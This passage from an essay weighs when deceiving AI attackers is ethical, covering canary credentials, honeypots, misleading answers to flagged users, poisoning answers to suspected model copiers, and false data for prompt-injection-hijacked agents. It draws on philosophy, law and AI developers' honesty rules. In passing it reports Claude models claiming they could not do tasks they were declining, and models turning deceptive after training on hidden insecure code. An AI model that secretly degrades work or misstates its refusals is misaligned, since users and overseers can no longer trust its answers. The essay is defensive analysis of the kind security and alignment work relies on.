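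Appeals require fewer reviews because only people who object need one. OpenAI lets flagged Codex users regain access by verifying their identity, and Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists. Both depend on users knowing that they have been restricted. A developer that uses deception could tell users afterwards, once a reviewer had cleared them, but by then they may have acted on the deceptive answer. If it also told users who had not been cleared, it would warn the attackers among them.

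### Missing measurements

Most studies of deceptive defences count how many attackers the defences stop but report little about harmless users. Roh and colleagues are a partial exception, because they ran a harmless crawler after every test with decoys and recorded how their router classified it. But a crawler that browses normally is easier to recognise as harmless than a customer's AI agent looking for a way around an error, or a nurse asking about overdoses.

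The tests would also have to be much larger. In the base-rate example, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in about 10,500 harmless requests for attackers to outnumber innocent people among those deceived. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take a test of more than 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. AgentShield had no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, which is good by the standards of this research but still consistent with a true rate of 0.8 percent. At that rate, about 99 percent of the people flagged in the example would be innocent.

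Even an accurate false-positive rate would not show how much harm each mistake causes. To find out, researchers would have to give volunteers safe but misleading answers, then measure how many noticed, how many acted on the answers and how long the false belief lasted after a correction.

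## When deceiving an AI system is legitimate

Deceiving an AI system can mean three things. A defender may mislead only a program, as when an attacker's automated judge gives a high score to a meaningless string of emoji. A defender may also mislead the person running the program, as when ARTEX reports a planted secret to its operator as genuine. Or a developer may have an assistant tell its own user falsehoods.

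Misleading a person needs a justification, which that person's attack may provide. Misleading a program wrongs nobody unless the program has interests that count morally. A false answer from an assistant also breaks the expectation of honesty that its developer created and that people rely on when they use it.

A fake password planted for an intruder to copy breaks no expectation of honesty. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where a friend was hiding, but he told his students that he could pack his luggage to make onlookers think he was leaving on a journey. The onlookers had no right to know his plans, and he would have told them nothing false. A planted fake password, or canary, is like the packed luggage. An assistant's answer is different because it is a statement to someone who asked.

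### Deception as self-defence

The main argument for deceiving attackers treats it as self-defence. It has three premises:

1. The attacker has forfeited any claim to the truth from the defender.
2. The deception is necessary to stop the attack, and its harm is proportionate to the harm it prevents.
3. The deception spares bystanders.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick supported the idea of forfeiture in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If people may kill to defend themselves, he argued, it would be strange if they could not lie when a lie would protect them better. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), also accepts lies in an emergency, such as a lie that saves a murderer's intended victim, but she denies that a person's wrongdoing alone justifies lying to them. A liar is in a poor position to complain about being lied to, but lying to them can still harm other people and weaken general trust.

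Forfeiture is also limited in scope. A burglar has no claim to know where the jewellery is, but if he swallows something from the medicine cabinet and asks whether it is poisonous, he should still get a true answer. Likewise, someone who has asked a chatbot how to make a toxic gas should get correct advice on treating exposure to it.

Someone forfeits a right only by doing wrong. OpenAI did not send its agents to attack Hugging Face, so forfeiture is a poor justification for deceiving OpenAI. Hugging Face could still have justified deception as self-defence. Most ethicists allow defence against an innocent threat, such as a sleepwalker with a knife, but expect the defender to do as little harm as possible.

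Bok tests whether a lie is necessary by first looking for a truthful alternative. A defender who knows about a leaked key can remove it, which prevented as many thefts in Ghifiardi's test as replacing it with a canary. The canary's alarm justifies the deception, because no truthful notice could provide one. An assistant's developer can use refusal as the truthful alternative. Once a filter has caught a dangerous request, refusing withholds the information as completely as lying does. Lying can then only affect what the attacker does next, which matters against a program that will try thousands more prompts but much less against a person who asks once.

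Decoys are a more proportionate defence than false chemical procedures. A decoy wastes an intruder's time and perhaps some money on model fees, while a false procedure could injure whoever follows it and their neighbours.

Sparing bystanders is the hardest condition for an assistant to meet, because most of the people its filter flags may be innocent. A mistaken flag also undermines the other reasons for deception, since an innocent person has not forfeited the right to an honest answer and there is no attack to stop. The case for deceiving someone therefore depends more on the evidence that they are an attacker than on any principle about lying to wrongdoers.

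### Bok's publicity test

Bok also proposes a test of publicity, under which the liar must be able to justify the lie openly to reasonable people, including those it might affect. A defender can meet this test without revealing the details of a particular trap. A company could say publicly that it plants fake passwords in its network, and few customers would object. A developer would have more trouble defending a chatbot that gives false answers about overdoses to anyone its filter flags, because the filter might flag nurses who need accurate answers.

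Sidgwick thought that some acts could be right only if they stayed secret. Anthropic made a practical version of this argument when it argued that hiding the limits on Fable 5 allowed those limits to be narrower. Bok counters that liars tend to overestimate the good their lies do and overlook the harm. In Anthropic's case, outsiders had only the company's word that the secrecy was worth it.

### Ruses and perfidy

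The law of war separates acceptable from unacceptable deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of international law. Its examples are "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to surrender or to be civilians in order to attack.

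The ban protects signals that other people need. If soldiers used white flags to set ambushes, their enemies would start shooting at people who really wanted to surrender. A dummy tank does no comparable damage, because nobody's safety depends on believing that enemy tanks are real.

The article applies only to armed conflict, not to ordinary computer crime. But defenders can draw on it to ask whether innocent people rely on the thing being faked. People rely on medical advice, safety warnings and notices that someone has stolen their password, but not on an unadvertised server inside someone else's network.

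Attackers abuse trusted signals too. When they claim to be authorised security testers, as the GTG-1002 operators did, they make the claim less useful to real testers.

### Honeypots and entrapment

Critics sometimes describe honeypots as entrapment. In American criminal law, defendants can claim entrapment if government agents induced them to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a Nebraska farmer's conviction for ordering illegal pornography because government agents had sent him letters and surveys for more than two years before he placed the order.

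A company's honeypot normally falls outside this rule because the company is not acting for the government. An intruder who broke into a network to reach the honeypot would also struggle to show that the honeypot induced the crime.

The moral idea behind the rule, that nobody should create an offence to punish it, still applies to some traps. A fake key on a page that customers' agents read could lure an agent whose owner intended nothing wrong, as happened to the legitimate agent in one of Ghifiardi's tests. Some misleading answers also encourage the user to continue. CMPE ends its answers with a follow-up question, and HoneyTrap is designed to prolong the conversation. A curious student might then ask for things they otherwise wouldn't have. A developer who wants to ban or report a user should therefore rely on what the user did before the encouragement began.

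### Anthropic's honesty rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". Anthropic does not make this an absolute rule but wants it to work almost like one, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to like an unwanted gift. Claude may withhold information and may decline a task without giving a reason.

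The same standard covers secretly giving weaker work, which AI researchers call sandbagging. If Claude helps with only part of a task, or does it less well than it could, it should say so. Anthropic compares this to being a "transparent conscientious objector". Even when a business restricts what Claude does in its product, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

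Anthropic gives reasons for Claude to be honest that go beyond ordinary morality. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to trust what these systems tell them. Claude also talks with so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The second reason also applies to lies told to attackers, because other users will hear about those lies and wonder whether a filter has mistaken them for attackers.

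Training a model to deceive some users could also affect how it treats others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave deceptive or harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. A model might safely learn a narrow, well-explained exception, but a developer would have to test this. Permitted deception would also make unwanted deception harder to detect, because an investigator who found a deliberately bad answer would first have to work out whether the developer had intended it.

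Claude does not always meet the standard. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes Claude models saying they could not do something when they were declining to do it. According to the current web page for *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, generally available models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

The constitution guides Claude's behaviour, but not everything Anthropic does to Claude's answers. Five months after publishing it, Anthropic released Fable 5 with software that secretly weakened some answers, which Claude is not supposed to do by its own choice. Users cannot tell whether the model or the company weakened an answer, so they can trust the answers only if neither secretly weakens them.

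### OpenAI's exception for dangerous information

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has allowed some lies. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks responses from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. When even a refusal would give away dangerous information, the model should answer "as if it did not know the information".

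In one example, a user lists three chemicals and the steps for combining them, hoping to confirm that they make a weapon. A refusal would suggest the guess was right. In the approved answer, the assistant says it is not aware of any such use and offers to guess at what each step does. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, though it is also a false statement about what the model knows. It is still much milder than misdirection because the user receives no false procedure.

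The exception exists because a determined user could reconstruct a secret by guessing one word at a time and watching for a refusal. OpenAI considers such attempts extremely unlikely in normal use.

That version of the Spec also let businesses override the model's honesty. In another example, a company tells its chatbot to conceal which model it runs on, and the chatbot tells a user that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that a business that uses the model to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

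OpenAI has since issued newer versions of its Model Spec, including one on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the new guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, which it describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Feigned ignorance seems inconsistent with that description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with an older one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

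Models also don't always follow such documents. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Spec ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. A model that often misapplies its rules may also misapply a rare permission to lie.

### Announcing the deception in advance

A developer could answer the objection about trust by stating in its terms that it gives false answers to accounts when it has strong evidence of an attack. Police forces similarly announce that they use unmarked cars. Drivers can object to the practice in advance, and those who obey the law have little reason to worry.

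People already accept falsehoods they have agreed to, as in games and fiction. Some also accept them when the truth comes out quickly. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a personal code that permits an untruth for a joke only if it is harmless and lasts no more than a few minutes. An announced policy would give users some warning, but a user the filter wrongly flagged would not know the policy applied to them and might never learn the truth.

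The developer also could not say in the announcement which answers to doubt, so people would doubt every answer on subjects where the filter often makes mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 requests, and all 100 are among 1,000 honest questions about poisons. If the developer gave a false answer to every flagged request, one in ten honest questions about poisons would get a false answer, and a pharmacist who read the policy would be right to stop using the service.

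Fable 5 came close to a real test of this policy. The model's system card disclosed the hidden limits, but researchers objected. Anthropic then told flagged users that a limit applied, which answered the objection but also ended the deception.

Announcing decoys on a network does not cause this problem, because honest people have no need to rely on them.

### Consumer-protection law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission treats a practice or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to deceive them. Secretly giving a paying customer weaker answers could easily meet this test, because quality is much of what the customer pays for. Disclosing this deep in the terms of service might not protect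 the developer, since the commission considers the overall impression customers receive.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading omissions, but it protects consumers rather than businesses. A company that bought access to a model would have to rely mainly on its contract and on other laws. Someone who opened accounts under false identities to copy the model would have little chance of winning a complaint, but a customer whom the developer wrongly suspected of copying would have a much better chance.

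These laws matter little for a canary inside a private network, because an intruder is not a customer. They could matter if a company placed bait where customers' agents would find it and then cut off a service those customers had paid for.

### Whether deception can wrong an AI system

Deceiving an AI system could wrong the system itself if it had experiences or interests that mattered morally. Nobody knows whether any current system does. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20 percent. That is weak evidence, because training shapes what a model says about itself. The researcher Kyle Fish gave a similar estimate of 15 percent in 2025, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV reject the idea that AI could be conscious.

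Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has banned users from "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models. The rule applies only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and it exempts testing and research. A trap that protects a network has an obvious purpose, so it would probably not break the rule even if it frustrated the agent for hours.

If attacking agents did have interests, defenders could still resist them. But an agent that follows its operator's instructions resembles an innocent threat, which a defender should stop with as little harm as possible. A canary that leads to a quick disconnection would do very little harm. Mantis's endless directories, which usually held an agent until the test ended, would be harder to justify if being stuck there were unpleasant for the agent.

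In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that developers may sometimes deceive their own models to prevent misuse or test for dangerous behaviour, if they also treat the models well in other ways, such as by making them honest offers. Finnveden says developers should also tell some copies of the model about the deception and let them object. But Finnveden thinks it could be wrong to deceive a model in especially bad ways, such as begging it for trust and then immediately betraying it.

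### Keeping honest communication possible

Finnveden's main concern is practical. If a future model's goals conflict with its developer's, the developer might want to offer it something in return for admitting this, helping with safety research, or showing its full abilities in a test. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control what it sees and routinely test it with invented situations.

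Redwood Research's essay argues that false information about weapons and fake opportunities to misbehave don't have to destroy this trust. Both are very different from a negotiation, so a developer can use them and still promise to be honest when it makes the model an offer. The developer could also tell the model that some of its information on dangerous subjects is false, without identifying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call this deception, and expects the model's uncertainty to provide most of the protection.

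The essay makes three proposals for situations where trust matters most. Developers should not make fake offers or stage situations that closely resemble real ones. They should choose a particular string of text and always be honest when it is present. They should also compensate models for any harm they suffer from helping people, especially if deception led them to help.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a sample company policy. Only a few authorised staff could place statements between "honesty tags", and the company would filter the tags out of everyone else's messages. An official would check every use each quarter. The company would also keep its models' weights, along with records of situations where it had deceived them, so that it could compensate the models later. The policy has exceptions for false statements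 in the initial training data and for models that the company has warned not to trust the tags.

These proposals suggest that defenders should avoid trapping attacking agents with fake offers from the agents' developers. For example, a defender might plant a message that appears to come from an agent's developer and offers the agent a reward if it stops and identifies its operator. If such fakes became common, models would learn to disbelieve genuine offers. A fake password carries little of this risk, because nobody needs models to believe that every password they find is real.

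### A canary on one's own network

A canary credential in a private part of a company's network is legitimate. It misleads only those who take and use a credential that nobody gave them, it provides an alarm that would be hard to match with honest methods, and the company could defend the practice in public.

The case for a canary is weaker when customers' agents are likely to find it. Even on a private network, briefly cutting off access is easier to justify than publicly accusing someone.

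### A false weapons answer to a flagged user

The strongest argument for lying here is the scale of the possible harm. If a false answer prevented one biological attack, deceiving many innocent scientists might seem worthwhile.

But the developer can refuse instead, and the flagged user then gets nothing useful. A lie adds protection only if it stops the user from trying again or going elsewhere, and an expert with a laboratory may eventually expose it. An assistant should refuse rather than mislead innocent scientists, and risk hurting someone with a false procedure, for such an uncertain benefit.

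Feigning ignorance is easier to defend when a refusal would confirm a guess, but here too the model has a truthful alternative. It can refuse all questions of a certain kind, so that a refusal doesn't reveal whether the guess is right. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec takes this approach to some questions about confidential instructions. In chemistry, it would mean refusing many more harmless questions.

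Misdirection is more acceptable when a program has already sent hundreds of variations on a forbidden request and there is no sign that a person is reading the answers. Even then, the answers should be useless rather than plausible but wrong, in case someone reads them later.

### Secretly degraded answers for a suspected copier

A company that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model has a weak claim to honest service. But the developer sees accounts rather than the companies behind them, and one reseller in the campaigns against Claude mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If the developer had secretly weakened its answers to those accounts, the unrelated customers would have paid for worse answers without knowing it.

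If the poison worked, it could also harm people who later used the copied model. They would get its errors, and they might know nothing about how its developer had trained it.

The developer can openly close suspected copiers' accounts, limit their use or withhold the model's reasoning. These measures don't always work, since copiers replace banned accounts, but poisoning has also been unreliable so far. Secretly degrading answers on suspicion alone is therefore not legitimate. Adding fake tools to the traffic, as Claude Code could do, is easier to defend if honest customers still get the same answers.

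### False data for a hijacked agent with an innocent owner

Suppose a customer's AI agent reads an email containing a prompt injection and starts trying to download a supplier's private records. The customer has done nothing wrong, so the supplier cannot claim that the customer has forfeited the right to the truth. The supplier may still defend its records, as it could against anyone who poses a threat through no fault of their own.

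The supplier should block the agent if that is enough. It may also briefly give the agent a fake record if this helps identify the attacker. But the agent may still be doing its owner's ordinary work, and could copy a false price or delivery date into the owner's files. The fake record should therefore contain nothing the owner could mistake for real business information, and the supplier should tell the owner what happened as soon as possible. Planting instructions that make the agent delete files or run code would harm the owner rather than the attacker.

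The supplier has more freedom to deceive a hijacked agent when the agent is its own. AgentShield's fake tools, for example, return only an error, and the business that installs them has chosen to deceive its own software. It still has to keep false data from reaching the employees and customers who rely on that agent.
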